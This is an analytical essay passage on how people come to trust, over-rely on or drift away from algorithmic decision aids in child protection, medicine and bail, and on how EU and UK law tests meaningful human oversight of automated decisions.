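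How much someone trusts a model can differ from how much they rely on it. A manager who thinks little of the model may follow it anyway because her supervisor reverses her dismissals, and one who thinks highly of it may still open every file. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when someone's own first decision matches the advice, their agreement doesn't show whether they relied on it.

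When an analyst writes the briefings, the manager has to judge both the model and the analyst, but she sees only their combined work. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged a human adviser, an AI assistant and the two as a team. Advisers who made errors lost trust, and whether or how the AI stepped in made no significant difference. Unlike the manager, those participants could see that the adviser had made the error. At the Dutch police station, patrol officers thought more and more highly of crime predictions that the intelligence officers had largely stopped using.

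Trust is *calibrated* if it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability. When 60% of the model's flags are right, a manager with calibrated trust expects 60% to be right, and when the figure drops to 50%, her expectation drops to 50% too. Calibrated trust can therefore be low. It also has to be placed in the right source, because a manager who correctly expects six in ten briefings to be good may misjudge how much the model contributes to that result.

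### Early errors and long runs of success

A formula shows how a careful person's trust would move. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use it as a benchmark for people who learn after each case whether an AI was right:

new estimate = (*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*).

Here *p* is the person's starting estimate of how often the AI is right, *c* and *f* are the numbers of correct and wrong outputs since then, and *S* is the weight of the starting estimate, measured in cases.

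Suppose the manager's estimate starts at 60% with *S* = 10, and the first three flags are all wrong. Her estimate falls to 6/13, or 46%. If the same three errors come after 500 flags, 300 of them right, it falls only from 60% to 59.6%. Early errors reduce trust much more than later ones, which is reasonable for someone with little other evidence.

The formula assumes the AI's reliability never changes. Suppose precision drops to 50% after those 500 flags. After another 100 flags, the manager's estimate is still 58%, while a colleague who started on the day of the drop estimates 51%. The experienced manager's estimate is less accurate because she has seen more cases, even though she has weighed every one correctly. She could give old cases less weight, but then she would also react more to ordinary bad luck.

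Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with 240 participants and 7,200 decisions, and found that participants' stated belief about the AI did not change after feedback in 67.3% of cases. When participants did change their stated belief, they changed it on average by nearly as much as the formula implies, and they were more likely to change it when the result surprised them. The unchanged answers are weak evidence that people ignore feedback, because people may round away small changes. With *S* at 10, a person who expects the AI to be right 70% of the time should go up to only 73% after a success, but should drop to 64% after a failure.

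People can rely heavily on an algorithm after only a short run of correct outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Every radiologist saw the same run of ten correct suggestions, so the experiment doesn't measure how much that run contributed to their reliance.

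Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that people in his experiments relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers than when it helped them deliberate. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. If the same happens at the agency, a briefing that begins "investigate" would save the manager time at first but make her worse at catching errors within a year.

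### What people learn without the answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people tended to rely heavily on a chatbot from the start and to pull back only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue for a particular answer, which in the first four conversations was correct every time, half the time or never, depending on the group.

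Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation accepted the advice of a chatbot with a perfect record 67% of the time, and that of one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants were no less likely to accept advice from the chatbot that had always been wrong.

Even feedback helped only partly. In the first of the four experiments, participants heard the correct answer every time, and the rate at which the always-wrong chatbot changed their minds fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. But the chatbot then changed the minds of 61% of them on a fifth question, which the researchers had picked because the participants were unsure of it. A reviewer is likely to be unsure in the same cases where she most needs to know whether to follow the system.

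Participants could tell that a chatbot was often wrong but not why. Those whose chatbot was always wrong rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely. A manager who found her analyst's briefings unreliable would have the same difficulty. She would need to know whether he was careless or deliberately misleading her, since more training would help only with carelessness.

People may also trust a machine and a person differently. Participants in one of the experiments accepted advice from a chatbot 83% of the time and from another participant 65% of the time, and a good record helped the chatbot more. Spatola, however, reports that human expertise influences people more than algorithmic expertise does. The results may differ because a fellow participant has no special claim to know physics. The manager may trust an analyst with ten years in child welfare more than any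 score because of that experience.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The participants who learned were told the correct answer after every case. The manager mainly finds out whether the model was right about the families she investigates, so she can miss a serious fault in it.

In the running example, the model flags 150 of the 200 harmful referrals along with 100 harmless ones. Suppose it deteriorates and flags only 100 harmful referrals and 67 harmless ones. It now misses half of the children who will come to harm, up from a quarter. But 60% of its flags are still right, and if the manager investigates only flagged families, her investigators will report the same success rate as before. She might hear about some of the missed children, but perhaps years later and from another agency.

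Selective feedback can also keep trust too low. If a manager's first few flags happen to be wrong, she may start dismissing flags, and she then stops getting the results that would have shown her that six in ten are right. If she had trusted the flags too much, she would have learned this by investigating them. But if she trusts the model's "low risk" ratings too much, she doesn't find out, because she doesn't investigate those cases.

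Successful action can also hide that a flag was correct. If an investigator finds the Hills a childminder and the children come to no harm, the flag may go into the records as a false alarm.

### How many cases it takes to notice a decline

Even with honest and complete feedback on flagged cases, a moderate decline is hard to see. Suppose the model's precision falls from 60% to 50%. The manager wants a test that raises the alarm wrongly only 5% of the time if nothing has changed, and that detects the fall 80% of the time if it has happened. The standard approximation for the number of flagged cases she needs is

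*n* = ((1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842 × √(0.5 × 0.5)) / 0.1)² ≈ 150.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit, the 0.842 comes from the 80% target, and the 0.1 is the size of the fall. The square roots measure how much results vary by chance. In 150 cases she would expect 90 correct flags from the old model and 75 from the new one, and chance alone commonly moves either figure by about six. She could reasonably worry if she counts 80 or fewer. If she learns five outcomes a week, she will need 30 weeks.

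| Precision falls from 60% to | Known outcomes needed | Time at five a week |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 600 | over two years |
| 50% | about 150 | 30 weeks |
| 40% | about 37 | 7 to 8 weeks |
| 30% | about 16 | 3 weeks |

Her impressions after a month are nearly worthless for detecting a fall in accuracy. She will have seen 20 outcomes, perhaps 10 of them correct when she expected 12, and an unchanged model would do that badly about a quarter of the time. This calculation also overstates her ability to notice a fall, because it assumes that the fall happens all at once, that she knows the old figure was 60%, and that she keeps a tally, which few busy people do.

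The delay matters less if the only result is more false alarms. Over the 30 weeks, the agency would make about 75 needless visits instead of 60. But the same arithmetic applies to a rise in missed cases, where she learns far fewer outcomes and each error does more harm.

An analyst can hide the decline in accuracy from the manager. After the decline, 100 flags contain 50 correct ones and 50 false alarms. Suppose the analyst recognises 17 of the false alarms and leaves them out without telling the manager. The manager then receives 83 flags, of which 50, or about 60%, are correct. That is the same rate she saw before the decline, so even a perfect tally would not reveal the change. She might notice that she receives fewer flags, but only if she knows how many to expect.

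The analyst has spared 17 families an unnecessary visit, which justifies the manager's confidence in his briefings but not in the model. If the agency extended the model to an office with no analyst, or replaced him with software that passes on every flag, precision would be 50%. Conversely, if a new analyst starts dropping good flags, the manager may blame the model even though it hasn't changed.

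### Physicians with a failing aid

A trial by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether medically trained people notice a much steeper decline (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). The researchers describe the 48 participants as physicians, but more than a third were final-year medical students. The participants classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten, with recommendations from an aid. The researchers told them the aid had been 96% accurate in validation.

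The researchers had edited the recommendations to make the aid steadily worse. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong. The sound also no longer matched the picture, which was a further clue that something had broken.

| Block | Aid correct | Physicians correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | More than the aid, less than physicians working unaided |
| 3 | 50% | More than the aid, less than physicians working unaided |
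| 4 | 0% | 58% |

In the first block, the physicians would have done better to accept every recommendation, and in the other three they would have done better without the aid. In the last block, the aid was always wrong, and the physicians were right in 58% of cases. Because there were only two possible answers, every wrong answer matched the aid's recommendation, so the physicians still followed the aid in 42% of cases.

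Only six of the 48 participants said afterwards, without being asked, that the aid had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed them. Trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, although the aid had gone from nearly always right to always wrong.

Half of the physicians classified each recording before seeing the recommendation and could then revise their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to protect them, but in the last block these physicians got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Each group had 24 people, and individuals differed widely, so the result is stronger evidence that judging first gives no reliable protection than that it does harm.

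Over the four blocks, the physicians lost confidence in their first judgements, although these didn't become less accurate. This may explain what went wrong. Nobody told the physicians the correct diagnosis after each recording, so their main clue that the aid was getting worse was that it disagreed with them more often. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time on her own and makes her errors independently of the aid's. She would disagree with the aid about three times in the first block and seven or eight times in the last. This is a large increase, but she can't tell from it who is wrong. If she believes that the aid is right 96% of the time, she should conclude that it is right in almost nine disagreements out of ten.

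Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians noticed the disagreements and blamed themselves. If so, the published accuracy figure, which was meant to help them calibrate their trust, would have made the failure harder to see. The trial had no patients, no other clinical information and an unusually fast decline, so hospital physicians might do better or worse. They would have more evidence to weigh against a wrong recommendation, but they would have less time and would probably have already seen months of good results.

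### Loss of practice

A reviewer's judgement may also weaken if she stops using it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software before and after their centres introduced it. According to the HMP Global Learning Network, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The data are consistent with a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

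The study was observational, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the result.

A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 32% to 40% with the software and fell to 36% after its removal, but once the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy, the odds of finding a growth were about the same after removal as at the start. Experienced doctors' rate stayed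 between 27% and 28%.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the disagreement. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while the doctors were still using the software for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up. The loss may therefore be a temporary drop in attention that ends when doctors stop using the software. That would be good news for doctors who give up such a system, but less so for those who use it every week and must occasionally work without it. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, though, unaided detection didn't decline after the software was introduced, and the letter *Long-term learning and not deskilling* presents this as reassuring.

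The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, and the data for the inexperienced doctors as a group are consistent with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of finding a growth. An individual doctor can also learn little about her own skill from her results. The researchers planned 1,376 colonoscopies per phase to detect a rise in the detection rate from 30% to 35%. If a doctor's finds fell from 28 in one set of 100 colonoscopies to 22 in the next, she could reasonably put it down to chance.

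Good results with a system don't show how well people would do the task without it. In an experiment that the MIT Media Lab describes, a chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it, and the researchers had to test separately whether people had become better at the task themselves. No comparable test seems to exist for managers who read briefings. A manager who hasn't opened a family's file in five years may have lost the skill she would need to notice a bad briefing, and she couldn't tell from her daily work.

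### Why judges drifted back to old habits

Reliance can also fade. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, used records of more than a million criminal cases to study Kentucky's 2011 law on risk assessment. The law significantly changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of defendants released before trial, presumably because many defendants released without money bail would otherwise have paid it. Both changes eroded over time as judges returned to their previous habits.

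Albright compared defendants on either side of the cut-off and found that the recommendations influenced judges. Stevenson's results show that such an effect may not last. The effects that Haim and Vaithianathan found in child protection also faded.

Selective feedback is one possible explanation for the drift in Kentucky. A judge who follows a recommendation to release 100 defendants, each with a 20% risk of misconduct, can expect about 20 failures. If she had jailed them all, she would never have learned that 80 would have behaved. After a few years, she remembers many failures from following the recommendation but none of the unnecessary detentions it prevented. Failures to appear and crimes before trial did increase under the law, so judges may have been responding to a real problem.

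Other pressures pushed in the same direction. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* summarises a report that partly blames the politics of how judges win and keep their jobs. Judges may also fear that a questionable score will undermine the legitimacy of their decisions, a concern that *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines in pretrial release decisions.

Differences between the heart-sound trial and the Kentucky courts help explain why the physicians followed a failing aid while the judges drifted away from the recommendations they were given. The judges had set bail for years before the law, had their own views about who was dangerous, and could depart from a recommendation with a few words. The physicians faced an unfamiliar task and an aid with an impressive published record. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the less confident people were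 in their first answer, the more easily the chatbot changed their minds. The teams in Douglas County, who seldom deferred to a score, were also experienced and doing familiar work.

Spatola's participants also relied more on an AI that saved them effort by giving them the answer. People may use a tool less if it adds a step to their work. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports on a large trial in British general practice in which many doctors didn't use an AI stethoscope consistently. Mainly for that reason, the stethoscope didn't significantly raise the number of heart-failure diagnoses, although doctors who used it as intended made more of them. A manager can't overlook a recommendation in the first line of a briefing as easily as a doctor can forget to pick up a device.

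Fear of blame makes a child-welfare manager more inclined to follow flags, although it makes a Kentucky judge less inclined to follow recommendations to release. The manager is therefore likely to rely more on flags over time, but she may suddenly rely much less on "low risk" labels after one child is badly hurt.

These causes have little to do with the model's accuracy, so reliance can rise while a model gets worse, fall while it gets better, or stay the same when it should change. Suppose the manager rejects 25 of 250 flags in both her first and fifth years, but the number of false alarms among the 250 rises from 100 to 125. Her override rate is 10% in both years. If 20 of her first-year rejections were correct, she sent investigators to 80 families who didn't need them. In her fifth year she sends them to 100 such families, even if all 25 rejections are correct.

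## Responsibility and the legal tests of human involvement

Suppose the manager, after five years of following the model, dismisses a referral and the child is then badly hurt. The briefing labelled the case "low risk" and left out that the mother's violent former partner had moved back in. An inquiry will find only the manager's signature on the decision. Whether she deserves the blame depends partly on how much control she had. The family's lawyer may also ask whether a person made the decision at all.

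### The moral crumple zone

The title of *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) refers to people who had limited control over an automated system but take most of the blame when it fails. Their disgrace protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish notes that this can happen by accident as well as by design.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

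Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But they acted on wrong information, in a control room others had designed, at a plant whose managers had ignored a recurring blockage for weeks. The control panel was their intermediary, and they knew the state of the reactor only through it, as Nadia knows a family only through briefings.

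### Whether ignorance excuses the reviewer

Cases like this suggest an argument that goes further than Elish does:

1. A person is responsible for a decision only if she controlled it.
2. She controlled it only if she knew the facts that should have affected it.
3. The intermediary had those facts and she didn't.

Therefore she isn't responsible for the decision.

The third premise is often only partly true. The emergency physicians at Duke could examine the patient whatever the nurse told them, while Nadia has only the briefing. The second premise holds for facts that would have changed the decision. If the manager would have dismissed the referral even if she had known about the former partner, not knowing about him does not excuse her decision.

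The first premise is the weakest. An official can give up control in advance by choosing not to find things out, much as the drunk driver did by choosing to drink. So the natural reply is that officials have a duty to inform themselves, and a manager who neglected this duty can't plead ignorance. This applies to the Dutch police managers, who could have asked for the map.

How much the duty can demand depends on what checking costs and what it would reveal. If opening a file takes half an hour, reading all 1,000 would take 500 hours, and there would be little point in having an analyst. A sample is more reasonable. Suppose the analyst leaves something important out of one briefing in twenty. The chance that a random sample of *n* files includes at least one of these omissions is

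1 − 0.95^*n*,

which is 64% for 20 files and 95% for 60. Sixty files take 30 hours. A manager who hasn't spent 30 hours in five years testing her main source of information has neglected something she could easily have done.

The sample would have shown her that the analyst leaves things out, but not that he left out the former partner in this case. She is therefore to blame for relying on a source she never tested, which is a lesser failing than knowing about the former partner and doing nothing. If the agency gave her a few minutes per case and no access to the files, most of this blame belongs to the directors, who in effect decided that nobody would check. She might still have to explain why she signed for years without telling anyone that she couldn't check what she was signing.

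### Green's survey of oversight policies

Laws that require human oversight may make this kind of misplaced blame more common. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 documents that require or recommend such oversight: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about criminal-justice risk tools and Allegheny County's screening tool. He found three approaches.

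| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | Even nominal human involvement can avoid the restriction |
| Insist that a person keeps discretion | 14 | People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it, and its usual ingredients either don't help or are very hard to achieve |

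Policies on human oversight usually expect reviewers to have the authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information. Green's first criticism is that people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies expect. Police in London, for example, judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and automation bias persists even after training.

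His second criticism is that ineffective oversight makes bad tools look safe and shifts the blame to the people who operate them. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion". In Detroit, police arrested a man after a false face-recognition match. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, but he blamed "a horrible investigation", and the detective and his commanding officer were disciplined.

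The Detroit case only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. The detective could have looked for other evidence, so he had a good deal of control over the arrest and deserved some of the blame. Green grants that the investigation should have been better, but objects that blaming the detective drew attention away from the chief and the vendors, who had chosen to use such an unreliable tool.

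Green also criticises *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. The main weakness of relying on judges' discretion is that judges have to know how far a score influenced them, and Green cites evidence that people often don't. Green considers the court's reasoning circular, because a score that improves sentencing has to change some sentences, but the court's finding concerned only one sentence. A score can change some sentences without dictating any if judges treat it as one consideration among several.

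The strongest answer to Green's first criticism comes from evidence he didn't have. In Grimon and Mills's trial, child-protection teams protected children better with a score than without it, and the model alone would probably have done no better. Green calls it an open question how far better design could improve oversight. He is sceptical because organisations adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff and then ask the same staff to correct them. This objection is weaker in child protection, where staff have just read a report the model didn't use. A law could require conditions like these, in which reviewers have information the model lacks, instead of only requiring a human reviewer.

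This answer doesn't resolve the second criticism, because an agency could still blame reviewers for the errors they miss, even if they caught most of them. Green would require agencies to justify a tool publicly before adopting it. Liability rules can also help. The European rules discussed below place most of the legal duties on the organisation, so it can't meet them by disciplining a manager.

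### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The best-known restriction of Green's first kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

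European regulators do not read "solely" in Article 22 literally. Their guidance, which Green quotes, requires human oversight to be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". FPF (2022), a review of court cases by a privacy think tank, likewise concludes that "solely automated" processing can sometimes include human involvement. Under a literal reading, one signature would take a decision outside Article 22, so a family whose case the software closed would have more rights under it than a family whose case Paul signed without reading.

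The guidance expects a reviewer with both the authority and the competence to change the decision. With an analyst in the chain, these may belong to different people. Suppose the analyst studies every file and Paul signs whatever the analyst recommends. Paul alone has the right to decide the case, but only the analyst has judged it. A court might count them together as meaningful involvement or find that neither qualifies. If the analyst merely copies the score and Paul signs, nobody has judged the case and Article 22 should apply. Nadia would almost certainly pass the test, because she reads carefully and can say no. The test doesn't cover whether her briefing represents what the model produced.

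Binns (2019) states the general problem in a slide from *Explaining algorithms and automation*: "Upstream automation may fetter downstream discretion". In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) break this problem down into five complications for multi-stage decisions. All five would arise if the agency's software automatically closed the 750 unflagged referrals and the manager reviewed only the 250 flagged ones.

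- Human review may be adequate in general but miss a whole group. Here three-quarters of the families would get no human review, including 50 in which a child will come to harm.
- It is unclear which step is the decision. It could be the flag, the analyst's recommendation or the manager's signature.
- The law may count effects that a process could have, or only those it does have. The agency could say that closing a case changes nothing for the family, although an investigation would have changed a great deal.
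- An automated step can rule out some results before anyone looks. However good the manager is, she can't investigate a family she never hears about.
- Attention to the last step can distract from the importance of the earlier ones.

Binns and Veale argue that courts and regulators will struggle to draw clear, fair and consistent rules from Article 22 for many realistic processes. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed their article for Jotwell, thinks the last complication they raise may be the most significant, because earlier automated decisions shape the choices that the final decision-maker sees.

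### When the score is the decision

Two years later, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with part of this problem. SCHUFA, a German company, scores people's ability to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

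In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the court held that the score itself can be the decision. Article 22 applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. The effects were significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Where a score plays such a "determining role", Article 22 prohibits producing it unless an exception applies.

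The court gave two reasons that apply directly to intermediaries. First, when one company calculates a score and another makes the decision, the company that calculates could escape Article 22 by calling its score mere preparation. Second, the lender usually can't explain the score because it doesn't have the information, so the applicant would have nobody to ask. The second reason also applies to the manager, who couldn't tell a family why the model rated them as it did.

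The result depends heavily on the facts. It was not obvious that a score counts as a decision, and the court relied on the German court's account of how strongly lenders draw on scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

If the agency buys its scores from an outside company and the manager follows them in almost every case, the company's score is probably the decision. Adding an analyst between the company and the manager weakens the match between score and decision. If the analyst follows the score in 95% of cases, the manager follows the analyst in 95%, and their departures are unrelated, the manager's decisions match the score in about 90% of cases (0.95 × 0.95, plus a few in which the manager reverses the analyst's departure). Each further intermediary weakens the match slightly more, even if nobody involved exercises much discretion. The judgment leaves open how weak the match must be before the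 score stops playing a determining role, and whether the same reasoning applies when the model, the analyst and the manager all belong to one organisation.

A test based on how closely results follow scores also can't distinguish Ruth, who studies every file and has always agreed with the system, from Paul, who has always signed the files without reading them. Under this test, a score could count as the decision even though Ruth had some real control. That may be acceptable for the family, who would gain a right to an explanation.

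If the analyst replaces the output with his own view, the score doesn't determine the decision and the SCHUFA reasoning doesn't apply. A person has at least judged the case, which is what Article 22 is meant to ensure. But the family may still receive an explanation of a model that had no influence on the decision.

Article 22 remains in force unchanged, though the European Commission has proposed amending it as part of a wider simplification of EU digital law. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights group EDRi, reported that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop that amendment. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, the member states have agreed a negotiating position, but talks with the European Parliament can begin only once Parliament agrees its own. Enforcement may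 meanwhile be getting tougher. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. These requirements come much closer to the premises behind human review than Article 22 of the GDPR does. But they mostly concern what overseers are able to do, and someone who is able to override a system may never do so.

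The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical process in which software extracts information from CVs, converts it into numbers, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist, and recruiters make the final choice. A personnel officer might turn the shortlist into a page of notes, which a head of department reads before deciding whom to interview.

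The employer could assign oversight to the personnel officer. She sees the scores and could still put forward an applicant who just missed the shortlist, so this arrangement might well satisfy Article 14, even though the head of department never sees any output. If the employer assigned oversight to the head of department instead, notes alone would hardly enable him to interpret the output correctly. The test under Article 14 therefore concerns the person the employer picks, who isn't necessarily the last in the chain. A careful employer can use that choice to give oversight to someone with the relevant knowledge, but the same freedom allows a careless employer to present the officer's oversight as if it were the head of department's.

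Even the officer may lack information she needs. If the software relies on another company's language model, the software's provider may be unable to get that model's technical details. Punzi and colleagues warn that such gaps make it harder for the employer to keep meaningful oversight.

Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from some face-recognition systems before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The second check may add little if both people only compare the photographs.

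The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These dates don't depend on whether technical standards are ready. Systems already in use by then generally fall under the duties only if their design later changes significantly, although a separate rule covers those intended for public authorities. An employer could therefore run today's recruitment software for years without meeting Article 14. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that once the duties apply, organisations must still ensure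 that the people overseeing these systems have the necessary competence.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which includes risk scoring.

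The new wording puts the regulators' view of rubber-stamping into the statute. But organisations have less need to pass the test than before, because the Act also allows fully automated decisions in more circumstances. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) notes that the main exception is for decisions that use special categories of data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations that automate a significant decision must still offer safeguards, including human intervention on request.

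The statute doesn't expressly require the meaningful involvement to come from the last person in the process. The agency could argue that its analyst's work on the file is enough, even if Paul, the manager, signs without reading it. If that argument succeeded, the agency could satisfy the law through the analyst while telling the public that the manager was the safeguard. The argument would be weaker if the analyst only summarised the score. The duty to consider profiling would also count against the agency.

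Guidance from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), could settle the point, but it isn't final. Dechert reports that the ICO's draft guidance advises caution about letting tools make final decisions "rather than merely analyzing candidate data". That distinction emphasises the last step, whereas in the SCHUFA case the company had only analysed data and the CJEU still treated its analysis as the decision. British courts may take that judgment into account but don't have to follow it.

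Most of the Act's data-protection reforms took effect on 5 February 2026, and the ICO's consultation on the draft closed on 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* forecast final guidance in the summer and, no earlier than 2027, a statutory code that courts will have to take into account. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

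### Which tests look past the last person

The differences matter most for Nadia, the careful reader who depends on her analyst. In the last column of this table, the analyst has replaced the model's output with his own judgement, but she believes she is reading the model's output.

| Test | Whose part it examines | Likely result for Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as regulators read it | The person with authority to change the decision, usually the last | Passes, because she considers each case |
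| SCHUFA | Whoever produces the score, if it largely determines the result | Doesn't apply, because the score determined nothing |
| AI Act, Article 14 (high-risk uses, from December 2027 at the earliest) | Whomever the organisation assigns to oversight | Fails if she is the overseer, may pass if the analyst is |
| UK "meaningful human involvement" | Anyone who takes part in the decision, though the draft guidance stresses the final one | Passes, because both of them considered the case |

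Only the usual reading of Article 22 comes close to focusing on the last person alone. Yet Nadia's case passes three of the four tests, because they guard against too little human judgement and her office has plenty, though some is hidden from her.

Other parts of data-protection law may cover the analyst's hidden role. As Hildebrandt notes in Jotwell, the GDPR's general principles, including the requirement that data be accurate, apply to personal data whether or not Article 22 does. If a family's file records that the model rated them "high risk" when the analyst did, the family could argue that the record is false and have it corrected.

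## Ways to give the reviewer more control

An agency can pass most of these legal tests even if its manager doesn't know what the model produced. If the agency wants her to control the decisions she signs, it has to change what she reads, how she works and who checks the system as a whole.

### Showing the manager what the analyst changed

Printing the model's output beside the analyst's briefing is the easiest way to make the second premise true, that what the reviewer reads represents what the system produced. For the Hills, the page would show the score of 31%, what the score predicts and the threshold for a flag. If the briefing said "very high risk", Nadia would see that the family's score was barely above the threshold and that the strong wording came from the analyst.

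*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for noticing that a system has gone wrong. The overseer must have the right information, detect the relevant signs in it and interpret them correctly. A second column on the page meets only the first condition. The Dutch police managers could have looked at the crime map in any week but didn't. A raw number can also mislead, as the sepsis scores at Duke would have done. The page should therefore explain the score using past cases, for example by stating how many families in 100 with this score came to harm.

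A record of changes goes further. The software saves the output before the analyst opens it, then logs everything he removes, adds or replaces, with his name and a reason. Nadia's page could show a clickable line such as "two items removed, one added". In an example about air traffic control, Gaube and colleagues describe tools for replaying an incident and logs that nobody can alter afterwards, which include even the wind estimates behind a predicted flight path. A record of changes also helps the agency judge its analysts, and would have let the Dutch police check whether their officers' deletions were wise.

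Busy staff can keep a record if the software prompts them, as the San Diego nurses did, giving reasons for nearly all their responses to alerts. But the software logs only the work done in it. The Dutch officers eventually started from their own analysis in Excel, so a log of edits to the map would have shown almost nothing.

The agency can also limit the analyst's mandate by letting him comment on the output, disagree with it and put the important parts first, but not withhold or replace it. Duke's nurses worked under a similar rule. They had to phone about every red patient and could not diagnose anyone. In July 2025 the Dutch data-protection authority published guidance that requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. A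 manager can't consider all of these factors if the analyst chooses which ones she hears about.

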